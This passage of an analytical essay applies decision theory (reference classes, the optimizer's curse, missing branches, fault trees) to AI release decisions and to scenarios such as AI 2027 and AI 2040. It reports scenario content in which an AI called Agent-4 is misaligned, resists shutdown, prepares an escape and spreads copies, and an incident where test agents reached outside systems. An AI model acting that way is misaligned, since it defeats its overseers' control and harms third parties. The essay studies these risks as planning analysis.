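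Bent Flyvbjerg turned an idea of Kahneman and Tversky's into a method called reference-class forecasting. The planner chooses a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. In 2004, reviewers applied the method to a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh with a base estimate of £255 million. Using the record of other rail projects, they calculated that the budget had to be 57% higher, or about £400 million, to be 80% sure of staying within it.

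The developer in the running example could do the same with its monitoring. Its probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05 imply that monitoring would catch three out of four faults. Suppose its staff reached that figure by thinking through how the monitoring works. The developer then looks up the last 20 real faults in released models and finds that monitoring caught only 11. If the total chance of a real fault is still 0.20, the chance of a missed fault rises from 0.05 to 0.09. Releasing now is then worth 46 and a staged release 59, so releasing now goes from one point ahead to 13 points behind.

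The method depends on finding a good reference class. Scott Alexander's precedents for Plan A include nuclear arms treaties that held for decades and the Iran nuclear deal, which he says barely lasted two years. A forecaster would get very different answers depending on which one they used. There are no past superintelligences to count, so the method is more useful for the ordinary parts of such a plan, such as how long new inspection equipment takes to develop. Friedman points out that the plan's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or not on track, although its story goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

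Flyvbjerg doubts that honest optimism explains all the overruns. Promoters competing for approval also have a reason to understate costs. A reference class helps correct for this too, because a more persuasive story about a new project can't change the record of past ones.

### Uneven luck

Readers who know that a success story isn't a forecast can still go wrong when they compare it with a story about a rival plan set in a worse situation. Suppose a manager who wants to release now describes a case where the alarm is false and the release earns 100 points. The manager then describes a staged release in a case where the fault is real, monitoring misses it, and the plan loses 30 points. Releasing now appears better by 130 points.

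Most of that gap comes from the difference between the two worlds. In a false alarm, a staged release would have earned 70, which is 30 less than releasing now, so the choice accounts for 30 points and the state of the world for the other 100. Starting from the missed fault gives a different split. Releasing now would have lost 400 there, which is 370 worse than a staged release, so the choice accounts for −370 points and the state for 500. Both calculations add up to 130, but releasing now looks better in the first and a staged release looks better in the second.

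A fair comparison compares both plans in the same state. Releasing now scores 30 points higher than a staged release in a false alarm, 30 points lower if monitoring catches a fault, and 370 points lower if monitoring misses one. Weighting these differences by probability gives 24 − 4.5 − 18.5 = 1, which matches releasing now's one-point lead in expected value.

This mistake is harder to see in a long story than in a table with nine cells, because a writer can spread one side's good luck over many small events. The two endings of *AI 2027* avoid the crudest form of the mistake because Agent-4 is misaligned in both. Harms nevertheless calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

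Several of Harms's objections concern how people would behave. He expects leaders such as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to treat misalignment as a management problem that needs better oversight, when it calls for a different kind of mind. If one country stopped and went back to older models, the other would overtake it. If both stopped, developers who opposed the pause would take their models elsewhere. He also expects both governments to continue research in secret, and he finds the story's calm American election hard to believe.

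Of Harms's objections, the one about Agent-4 bears most directly on luck. By 2027 the AI would have read *AI 2027*, so it would know that a committee might vote to shut it down. Harms thinks it would prepare an escape before the vote, which means the preparations belong in both endings. They would make the slowdown far more dangerous but change little in the race ending, where Agent-4 achieves its goals anyway. Leaving them out makes slowing down look better than it would in Harms's version.

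The AI Futures Project acknowledges making optimistic technical assumptions, which affect the comparison differently. In the slowdown ending, researchers learn to align a model within months. The same discovery is presumably possible in the race ending, but nobody makes it. Both endings could therefore happen in the same world, one where slowing down helps. If alignment took ten years, OpenBrain might slow down, lose its lead and still have no safe model, so either vote might end in disaster. The two endings give a reader good reason to think the vote could matter, but no way to tell in how many worlds it would.

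A reader can test a pair of stories by moving a lucky event from one to the other. Suppose OpenBrain had voted to continue, but in November somebody had still questioned the frozen copies of Agent-4 separately, as researchers do in the slowdown ending. If that could have stopped Agent-4, the October vote was less decisive than it looks, and much of the difference between the endings comes from when somebody thought of that test.

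*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* compares the slowdown ending to a Hail Mary pass, a long and desperate throw at the end of an American football game. The team first tried to write an ending closer to its hopes, in which both countries stopped their leading projects and signed a treaty, but struggled to make it feel realistic. Harms doesn't object to hopeful stories and has written them himself, but he wants writers to label them clearly.

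### The optimizer's curse

A planner can avoid both of these mistakes and still expect too much from the plan it picks. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average).

The proof compares the plan with the highest estimate, which the planner chooses, with the plan that is truly best. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, which is its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best plan's error. Which plan is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so the best plan's error averages zero. The chosen plan's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors can affect which plan comes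 first.

The effect is largest when the plans are equally good, because the errors then decide everything. Suppose five such plans have independent errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high unless all five errors are negative, which happens only once in 32 times. Its average error is

∫ x · 5φ(x)Φ(x)⁴ dx ≈ 1.16

Here φ(x) is the normal density at x, Φ(x)⁴ is the chance that the other four errors are all below x, and the 5 is there because any of the five plans could come first. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-ranked plan will fall short of its estimate by almost 12 points on average. The average shortfall is 0.56 standard deviations with two plans and 1.54 with ten, so a planner who considers more options should expect a larger one.

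This may also explain some of the cost overruns Flyvbjerg recorded. If governments tend to approve the projects that look cheapest for what they offer, they will approve many whose cost estimates happened to be too low. Some projects would then go over budget even if engineers' estimates were right on average.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the planner would have expected before doing the analysis:

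corrected value = prior average + k × (estimate − prior average)

The factor k is the variance of the plans' true values divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. The more precise an estimate is, the closer its k is to 1 and the less it moves.

If all the estimates are equally rough, the correction lowers the winner's score without changing the order. If some are rougher than others, it can change the order. In the running example, the value of releasing now is five times as sensitive to the chance of a missed fault as the value of a staged release. Suppose separate teams estimate the two values, with standard errors of 10 and 2 points, and plans of this kind are usually worth about 50, with a standard deviation of 10. For releasing now, k is 0.5, and the estimate falls from 63 to 56.5. For a staged release, k is 0.96, and the estimate falls only from 62 to 61.5, which puts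 the staged release first.

A reader can apply the same correction to estimates for the plans in *AI 2040*. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives Lifland's medians as 72% for Plan A, 50% for Plan B, 45% for a version of Plan C with domestic regulation, 40% for ordinary Plan C and 25% for Plan D. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the others.

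The five figures average 46%. If we guess that each has an independent standard error of 10 points, k is about 0.66, which lowers the estimate for Plan A to about 63% and shrinks its lead over Plan B from 22 points to 14. Plan A would fall behind only if its own standard error exceeded 40 points. The optimizer's curse is therefore a reason to expect less than 72% from Plan A, but only a weak reason to prefer another plan.

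Shrinkage corrects only for random error, and the errors in Lifland's five estimates are unlikely to be independent. If he is wrong about how hard alignment is, his estimates for every plan are probably off in the same direction. He also spent months improving Plan A with his co-authors, who had much less reason to look for improvements to Plan D. No formula corrects for this uneven effort, but a supporter of Plan D could show how much it matters by making separate estimates.

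### The dispute over Plan A

*AI 2040* tries to tell readers in advance how to interpret it. According to Hamamoto, it presents the adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and the effects that would follow as a prediction. The story has to include both, along with events that are neither recommended nor predicted.

This is Richard Ngo's main complaint in his critique *Selective Optimism*. He describes the scenario as an optimistic forecast and says readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. His clearest example is the date when people hand over power to AIs. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the authors would too, so the year in their title marks an event they would rather see later.

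Ngo advised removing the later dates. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that critics would have mocked a scenario with no dates. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that superintelligence follows soon after the handover only "for narrative flow". He adds that if the AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure it is safe, people should give them until 2100. This answers Ngo's objection for readers of Alexander's post, but most people will hear only that the plan hands power to AIs in 2040.

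Ngo's deeper concern is that anyone writing an optimistic forecast makes a political decision about how optimistic to be. If forecasters leave out a slower path because they think voters would never accept it, officials may take the omission as evidence that even people who worry about AI don't want one.

Thomas Larsen, another of the authors, points in response to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. The group says in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it wrote "Plan A Assumptions" partly for this purpose. It wishes it had done better, but considers some blurring unavoidable in a scenario. Krier had also argued that anyone can design a scenario that favours the outcome they want. The group answers that this is very difficult, because ideas it liked often turned out to contradict other parts of the story and it had to choose between them.

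Requiring scenarios to be consistent rules out some convenient stories, but not lucky ones. A manager could write at length about a release in which the alarm turns out to be false, without any contradiction.

Friedman argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs, and listing the assumptions doesn't fix this. In the story, the American president rapidly directs private laboratories, reorganises data centres and commits the country to a decade-long agreement. In reality, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, states influence construction, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. China also becomes unusually open to outside inspection in the story. Friedman complains that each country acquires the other's strengths, with America gaining the power to command industry and China gaining independent auditing.

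The scenario openly assumes that America chooses well, but Hamamoto's summary of the shorter stories suggests that the stories about the rival plans do not. Under Plan A, the United States admits Chinese inspectors. Under Plan B, letting foreign inspectors into American data centres is out of the question, and under Plan C, talks with China fail because the United States refuses to admit Chinese inspectors.

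If the president alone decides whether to admit inspectors, this difference is legitimate, because admitting them is part of what Plan A means. If Congress or the courts could block them, that obstacle should appear in every branch, but one omits it. Lifland's estimates are fairer to compare than the stories, because he uses the median across different ways of carrying out each plan. They still assume that somebody attempts the plan, so they don't answer Friedman's doubt about whether anyone could.

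Mowshowitz defends the plan's reliance on unlikely events, but sympathetic readers disagree about how much it matters. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who first thought that too many improbable things had to go right, but then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and that Plan A was the best plan available. Tyler John had the same first reaction and still holds it, and he wants more nimble plans as well. Hobbhahn's point favours Plan A over other plans only if they would need as much luck or achieve less with it.

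Ryan Greenblatt gives a more useful defence, because he considers branches where things go less well. He says Plan A is reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation, and that verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. Lifland's estimates give this some support. If an attempt at a treaty produced only domestic regulation, he puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 45%, still well above the 25% for racing.

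Greenblatt's claim is more convincing for a deal that is weak from the start than for a strong one that collapses later. A weak deal might cover only the largest data centres and leave both countries roughly where they were. A strong deal that failed after several years could set off the faster race that Tom Davidson warns about. A defender of Plan A needs to show that the plan would still have its benefits if the deal failed in either way.

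### When to plan for the favourable branch

Sometimes a planner is right to concentrate on a branch that probably won't happen. *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’* argues that odds of success are for spectators, while participants have to weigh options. A participant does need some odds, but often fewer than a spectator does. If a favourable state has probability p, the expected advantage of one option over another is

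p × (its advantage in the favourable state) + (1 − p) × (its average advantage in the other states)

When the second part is zero, the better option in the favourable state is better overall, however small p is.

Suppose the developer in the running example must organise the engineers who respond to alerts. An alert comes only if there is a real fault and monitoring catches it, which has a 15% chance. The developer should still plan the engineers' work as if an alert will come, because without one it makes no difference how well they are organised.

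The probability matters again when the developer decides whether to have such a team at all. If the team costs 2 points in every state and raises the payoff of a caught fault from 50 to 70, it adds 3 points on average and is worth having. If the chance of a caught fault were only 5%, the team would add one point, which is less than it costs, and the developer should do without it.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that people should put most of their effort into preparing for unlikely futures in which they get lucky, such as one where the political will to slow AI down suddenly rises. The commenter compared these futures to "outs" in card games, the cards that could still win a player a losing hand. A plan written for a lucky branch has to succeed in that branch, since it has no other justification. The commenter didn't think Plan A was good enough for a sudden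 rise in political will, because it would let researchers go on publishing discoveries that might make superintelligence possible on modest hardware.

This reasoning supports writing Plan A much better than it supports adopting it. A small group spent about a year writing it. If the political will never appears, the group has lost most of that year's work, and perhaps also made the race with China seem more inevitable, as Ngo fears. Governments that adopted the plan would change what happens in every later branch, including the ones where the deal collapses, so anyone deciding whether to sign the treaty has to weigh those branches too. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to release a model now has to weigh the branch where monitoring misses a real fault, because it still loses 400 there if it has prepared only for a false alarm.

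Relying on luck is also harder to justify the more lucky events a plan needs. Suppose an ambitious plan is worth 100 if four independent events all happen, each with a 30% chance, and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is about 0.8. A modest plan worth 10 that depends on only one of those events has an expected value of 3. Friedman's crisis hotlines and limited inspections are closer to the modest plan, and a campaigner who much prefers Plan A's ending could still do more good by working on them.

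## What happens when branches are missing

The three states in the running example cover every possibility by assumption. A real developer has to list the states itself and may leave one out. If it does, it can rank the plans wrongly even when every number in its table is right.

Suppose the developer never considers that its monitoring might miss a fault. It lists only a false alarm and a caught fault, and scales up their probabilities from 0.80 and 0.15 to about 0.84 and 0.16 so that they add up to 1. The expected values change as follows:

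| Option | With all three states | Without the missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 63 | 87.4 |
| Staged release | 62 | 66.8 |
| Hold and retrain | 30 | 30 |

A near tie has become a lead of more than 20 points. The developer would also see much less reason to gather information. The extra test described earlier was worth 16 points with all three states, but it is worth only 1.3 without the missed fault. If running the test meant giving up 5 points, the developer would skip it and lose its protection against the forgotten state.

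Planners who avoid probabilities have the same problem. Without the missed-fault column, the maximum regret of releasing now falls from 430 to 30, which ties it with a staged release. A developer that judges each plan by its worst payoff would switch from withholding the model to releasing it in stages.

A planner can allow for forgotten states by adding a catch-all branch, labelled "anything else". Suppose the developer restores the missed fault, then adds a catch-all with probability c and gives it the same payoffs as the missed fault. The other three probabilities shrink in proportion, and the expected values become:

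- Release now: 63(1 − c) − 400c
- Staged release: 62(1 − c) − 30c

These are equal when c is 1/371, or about 0.27%, so a developer that sees even a 1 in 300 chance of such an outcome should choose a staged release.

That threshold is so low because releasing now scores 370 points lower than a staged release in the catch-all. If the gap were d points, a staged release would win when c exceeded 1/(1 + d), which is 3.2% for a gap of 30 and 9% for a gap of 10. An unlisted disaster that hurt both plans equally, such as a war, wouldn't affect their ranking however likely it was, so the missing branches worth looking for are those that would affect the plans differently. Some of these may favour a fast release, for example if the model turned out to be the best defence against a new kind of cyberattack.

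### Why people overlook missing branches

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice such gaps. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and works back to its possible causes. The full tree in their experiment, for a car that would not start, had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. A seventh covered "all other problems". The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by this failure and to estimate how many of the delays each branch caused.

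Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that the 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of delays to "all other problems". Another 29 saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief, to which the first group had attributed 39% of delays. They should have moved that 39% to "all other problems", for a total of 46.8%, but they put only 14% there. A third group of 26 saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They put 22.7% under "all other problems", which should have held 61.1%.

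Most of the missing share went to the branches that the students could see. Students with the first pruned tree answered almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist. They attributed 43.2% of delays to the battery and 14% to "all other problems". If we delete the same three branches from the full-tree answers and scale up the rest, as the developer did after deleting a state in the example, we get 43.3% and 12.8%. The match is looser for the other pruned tree, where scaling up would give "all other problems" 16.7%.

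In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. Someone who reads a deployment plan with a short list of dangers may similarly conclude that the release is safer than it is.

The researchers repeated the first experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Mechanics who saw the first pruned tree put 21.5% in the last category instead of 44.1%. They moved about 41% of the missing share to the right place, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree, so it seems a little harsh of Slovic and colleagues to describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. The difference is uncertain because only 29 mechanics took part. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by pruned trees but still adjusted too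 little.

The students may have been less careless than the figures suggest. Their instructions described the three visible branches as "major deficiencies", so anyone who trusted the diagram had reason to think the other causes were minor. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they call credibility, against two others, availability (unlisted causes don't come to mind) and ambiguity (it is unclear which causes belong in which branch). The credibility explanation would still be a concern for planners, because a company that publishes a plan also presents its list as the main risks, and readers may trust it for the same reason.

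### Splitting a branch makes it look more likely

The way a planner divides up the listed branches also matters. In the fault-tree research, people thought a branch was more important when they saw it as two separate branches. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In their theory, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

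P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If someone unpacks A into several specific possibilities, their combined support is usually greater than the support for A as a whole, because the details remind people of evidence they had overlooked. The judged probability of A therefore rises when someone unpacks A and falls when someone unpacks B instead.

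Suppose the developer's staff give "monitoring misses a fault" a support of 5 and everything else a support of 95, so the probability of a missed fault is 5%. A colleague then divides missed faults into those that stay dormant, those that appear only in rare languages, and those that look like normal use. If each gets a support of 3, the total is 9 and the probability rises to about 8.7%. Nobody has learned anything new about the model, but a staged release is now worth 58 and an immediate release only 45.

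The higher figure might be more accurate if the staff had forgotten about dormant faults. It might also be too high, because people can fill a long list with weak possibilities. Support theory describes how the judgement changes but can't show which figure is right. A fair planner would at least break down good and bad outcomes in equal detail.

Unpacking a category can also lower the probability people give it. Wisniewski and his co-authors found this effect when the description named an untypical example. They suggest that people interpret a category in terms of its typical members. A planner who illustrates "anything else" with a meteorite hitting the data centre may therefore lead readers to give it less weight than the label alone would.

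### Completeness in reactor safety

Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, a multimillion-dollar project that tried to estimate the probability of accidents such as a core melt. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's advances but concluded that "we are certain that the error bands are understated" (quoted by Slovic and colleagues). The group could not say by how much. Its reasons included inadequate data and poor statistics.

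Lewis's group still recommended using fault trees and event trees more widely, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives as one reason for publishing its *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981). An engineer can learn from a tree how one failure leads to another, even without trusting the final probability.

Leaving out a single branch can make a risk estimate far too low. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the electrical cables for five emergency core-cooling systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five. If each system has a 1% chance of failing when needed and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion. Adding a one in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables them all makes the risk about a million times higher. An analyst who left out the fire would underestimate the risk by that factor, even with perfect measurements of each system's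 reliability. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting five monitors as independent when all five use the same underlying model.

Risk analysts now call this completeness uncertainty, and the commission's later guidance treats it separately from uncertainty about a model's numbers or structure. Some omissions are deliberate, and the analyst can often put an upper limit on how much the missing possibility could matter. Others are unknown, so nobody can calculate a limit for them. Engineers rely instead on wide safety margins and several layers of protection, which may help whatever the cause of an accident.

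In the running example, the developer might know that a thief could steal the model but leave theft out of the analysis. If the chance of theft is at most 0.1% and the payoffs are no worse than for a missed fault, including it would change the comparison by at most 0.37 points, which is too little to overturn the one-point lead of releasing now. However, an analyst who leaves out ten such branches because each is small can get the wrong answer, since together they would add up to 1% and put a staged release ahead by 2.7 points.

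### Branches missing from AI scenarios

Even the most detailed AI scenarios have gaps of this kind. *AI 2027* gave the United States only one leading AI company, OpenBrain. In a long response to the scenario, Gatlen asked what had happened to companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He quotes Scott Alexander's earlier explanation that AI progress would become so fast that a lead of even a few months would turn into a large gap in ability. This is a good reason to expect one company to pull ahead, but by the same reasoning China's DeepCent should fall behind too, and it stays a close rival throughout the story. Gatlen also expected researchers and published work to spread ideas between companies, and thought the political influence of the large technology firms would stop the government from favouring one.

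The AI Futures Project supplied the missing case in its 2026 scenario, where NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs follow a month behind OpenBrain. The competition makes slowing down harder, because any company that pauses loses to its American rivals. When a NeuroMorph model causes four deaths in a hospital by removing a safety check, the company withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. It then starts using its next model internally without being sure the problem is gone, because OpenBrain's lead is growing.

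The extra companies also give the government options that the committee in *AI 2027* lacked. The president orders OpenBrain's Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to examine each other for misalignment. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The president shuts it down and can still rely on a strong American model. A planner who had read only *AI 2027* would miss both the added pressure to race and the chance to use one company's model to test another's.

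The shutdown doesn't end the danger. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it later spreads more copies around the world. It does this because the scenario also changes Agent-4 to resist being shut down. The group kept the timeline the same because changing too many things at once would make the results hard to interpret. But it also made alignment slightly easier and the government more competent, so readers can't tell how much of the difference from *AI 2027* comes from having more companies.

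Separating the effects of the two main changes would take four stories, one for each combination of a single leading company or several with an AI that resists shutdown or accepts it. *AI 2027* and the 2026 scenario cover two of them. Max Harms's criticism, that Agent-4 would have prepared an escape, outlines a third. The fourth, with several companies and an AI that accepts shutdown, would most directly show the effect of competition.

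*AI 2040* drew a similar complaint from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who wrote that it considers many possibilities but not one where the US government takes over the AI companies. The commenter argued that the legal powers already exist, and that presidential candidates competing to sound tough on AI would find a takeover hard to resist. A government that expected superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it in private hands, and one that didn't would have no reason to sign a treaty with China.

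This is one reader's view, and the group had imagined something close to a takeover in the multi-company scenario, where the president uses emergency powers to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. If a takeover is likely whatever strategy America chooses, it belongs in the stories of all five plans and might change their ranking. Friedman's doubts about how quickly a president could direct private laboratories would matter less if the government already owned them, but the risk that a few officials would gain too much power would be greater.

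In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real systems outside the test. In one of these incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Planners usually treat a test as the safe step before a risky decision, so a branch in which the test itself causes harm is easy to leave out. Here the test harmed a company that had no part in the decision to run it.

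The running example leaves this out too. It assumes that a model harms nobody while the developer holds it back, so the bottom row is 30 in every state. It also assumes that the extra test produces only information. If the test could cause an incident that loses 400 points, a 4% chance of one would cancel out the test's 16-point value.

Published plans and scenarios had covered parts of this branch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has rules for deploying a "High" model and for developing a "Critical" one, but neither set covers a model below "Critical" that damages an outside company during a test. Gatlen had come closer, predicting that fairly weak models would try to copy themselves out of a company's control and that some would be caught, which could serve as a warning. In the multi-company scenario, Agent-4 escapes. Both cases involve an AI that leaves to pursue its own aims, which isn't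 quite the same as an agent that reaches an outside company while taking a test. OpenAI's incident plan does cover this branch, because it applies whether or not anyone listed the cause in advance.

### Ways of finding missing branches

A planner can search for missing branches by combining factors systematically. In morphological analysis, analysts list the possible values of each factor, judge which pairs of values could occur together, and discard any combination that contains an impossible pair. Checking pairs takes much less work than checking whole combinations, since fifteen yes-or-no factors produce 32,768 combinations but only 420 pairs of values. In a related method, cross-impact balance analysis, analysts judge how strongly each factor influences the others and keep the combinations in which those influences are consistent.

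Checking only pairs can leave impossible combinations in the set. If a developer can afford any two of three safeguards but not all three, every pair passes the check even though the full combination is impossible. A worse problem is that the 32,768 combinations omit any factor nobody listed. The methods also describe only a final situation, not the events that lead to it.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that generates the events as well. An analyst first describes what each actor wants and which actions are possible, including what each action requires and changes. The analyst also chooses the outcomes that distinguish one future from another, such as which countries are at war, and sets a maximum number of events. The program searches for every outcome reachable within that limit and returns one story for each. It rejects stories in which actors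 behave without a reason or events have no consequences. It doesn't rank the stories by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage.

To illustrate the program, its developers started it from the situation on 1 January 2021, with six countries and a limit of five events. It produced eight combinations of wars, which involved five of the 15 possible pairs of countries. Three of those five pairs fought by the start of 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs did. Someone who picked five pairs at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three.

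That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the developers built the model after the wars had started and knew which countries to include. Abdelwahed and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration, not an independent test. Iran was also hostile to Israel and the United States in the starting data, so the program needed only two events to reach each of those wars. It reached the other war through an odd sequence in which Ukraine appeals to Iran for help against Russia before Russia attacks. A government that used this sequence to choose signposts would have watched for the wrong event.

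Another trial covered disruptions to shipping. For the Suez Canal, the program found the diversion of ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. It missed the shutdowns at European factories that followed in January 2024, because a shutdown in the model took more events than the limit of five. For the Panama Canal, it found that ships might divert but not that a company would move cargo across Panama by rail, because the model didn't include railways. A higher limit can reveal longer sequences of events, but not those that depend on something missing from the model.

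A language model could suggest a missing branch, because it doesn't need an analyst to list the possible events first. Researchers have already used generative AI tools in group scenario-writing exercises. Abdelwahed and colleagues warn that AI-generated scenarios read smoothly but often contradict themselves or include invented facts. A language model may also repeat the scenarios people have written about most, which are the ones a planner is least likely to have missed. It could still propose useful events for an analyst to check and add to a program like Polyscene.

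Outside reviewers bring knowledge that the planner lacks. The fault-tree experiments suggest that reviewers should list the dangers themselves before they see the plan, since even experts tend to accept the branches in front of them. Two independent lists also give a rough idea of how many dangers are still missing. Suppose one reviewer lists 12 dangers, another lists 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's dangers, so we can guess that the second also found half of all the dangers, which would make 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16, which leaves about four that neither reviewer found.

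This calculation fails if the reviewers think alike, because their lists will overlap more and make the planner's list look more complete than it is. Gatlen's response to *AI 2027*, for example, credits several of its points to Max Harms, so a planner who read both Gatlen and Harms shouldn't count them as fully independent. Adversarial games such as tabletop exercises can also turn up missing branches, but the referee decides which moves are possible and can rule out a surprising one before it becomes a branch.

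After searching for missing branches, the planner can add a catch-all branch for any that remain. Its probability is hard to choose because people tend to set it too low. Past records can help, such as the finding by Slovic and colleagues that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled. That figure includes failures from causes that no engineer had thought of, which a fault tree would leave out.

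A planner can also use a rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The rule estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind as the share of past cases that were the only one of their kind. Suppose that of 50 past faults in released models, four were the only ones of their kind. The chance that the next fault is of a new kind is then about 8%. The developer puts the chance of any real fault at 20%, so the chance of a new kind of fault is about 1.6%, about six times the threshold of 0.27%. The estimate assumes that the next model will go wrong in roughly the same ways as earlier ones, and a model with new abilities may not.

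The catch-all branch also needs payoffs, which can only be guessed because nobody has described its outcomes. In the running example, those guesses alone would decide between the top two plans. A developer that can't justify them can still prefer an option that leaves it more choices later, such as a staged release. That can work even if nobody identified the fault in advance, as long as the harm appears early and withdrawing the model would stop it.

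Withdrawal doesn't help with every surprise. If a thief copies the model during the first stage, the developer can cut off its customers but not the thief. Releasing now and staging the release might then both lose 400, and a catch-all of such cases would give no reason to prefer staging. Flexibility can also encourage people to take more risk. After governments built dams and levees, more people moved onto flood plains, and Slovic and colleagues report that average yearly losses rose even though floods became rarer. A developer that knows it can withdraw a model may likewise test it on the public sooner, with less checking beforehand.

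## Whether comparing branches improves judgement

It takes time to search for missing branches and write out the known ones, and the effort is only worthwhile if people judge plans better afterwards. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that stories about the future have this effect. He raised nine objections to *AI 2040*, starting with its format, and the AI Futures Project replied to each in July 2026.

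Krier thinks that anyone can design a scenario to favour an outcome. He also complains that a scenario fixes some assumptions in advance, so anyone who disputes it has to argue inside a framework that its writers chose. Like Ngo, he objects to mixing description, prediction and advice, and he thinks the level of detail can create "a false sense of coherence". He adds that the community behind these scenarios is extremely homogeneous and grades its own political forecasts selectively.

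He also worries about how readers will use the story. He compares scenarios like *AI 2040* to a highly leveraged bet because they recommend disruptive policies based on a stack of disputed assumptions about unprecedented change. He would rather governments kept their options open, learned by trial and error, and took precautions against a few risks such as engineered diseases.

The group concedes some blurring but argues in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the other ways of giving policy advice are worse. It says most papers on AI policy let their authors avoid making any real claims about the future. It also quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. The planners of the Normandy landings knew that events would depart from the plan, but they could not have coordinated the invasion without one. The group also says Plan A would allow ten more years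 of trial and error.

The Normandy comparison is a good argument for having a plan, but it doesn't address Krier's first objection. The generals had already decided to invade and needed many people to act together. A reader of *AI 2040* is still deciding whether to support the plan, and a story can help people coordinate while misleading them about whether the plan deserves support.

The exchange also gives some support to the group's claim that detail makes disagreements easier to locate. Because the document was detailed, Krier was able to reject a specific forecast, that the economy would grow by 50% in 2032, and a specific step in the argument, from AIs that can perform tasks to robots that firms can legally and reliably use for almost all labour.

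The two sides also disagreed about what their dispute was. One reader objected that some of the misrepresentations the group listed were ordinary disagreements about policy. One of the plan's authors attributed most of the dispute to Krier not believing in AI far more capable than people, but admitted to not understanding his views very well. The reader replied that they did believe in such AI and were still sceptical of the proposals. Another reader thought that companies and governments would never accept the plan's "total research transparency", which would make AI companies' training code and research public. An author answered that the plan would also work with weaker rules. That is hard to tell from the story, because it doesn't show which details the plan depends on.

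Frederike makes a narrower complaint about another scenario, *Europe 2031*, in which the continent acts too slowly on AI and ends up choosing between becoming an American protectorate, turning to China and fading into irrelevance. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike shares the scenario's sense of urgency but points out that it vividly describes the harm of failing to act on its premises and leaves out the harm of acting on them if they are false. In the running example, a story in which monitoring misses the fault would show the 430 points that holding the model saves over releasing it now, but not the 70 points that holding loses in the much likelier case of a false alarm.

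### Why a detailed story seems likely

Psychologists have found reasons to expect the effect that Krier describes. An event can't be less likely than the same event combined with something else:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone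 and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

The effect was smaller in other cases. Students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of both that fall and a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect this gap was narrow because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

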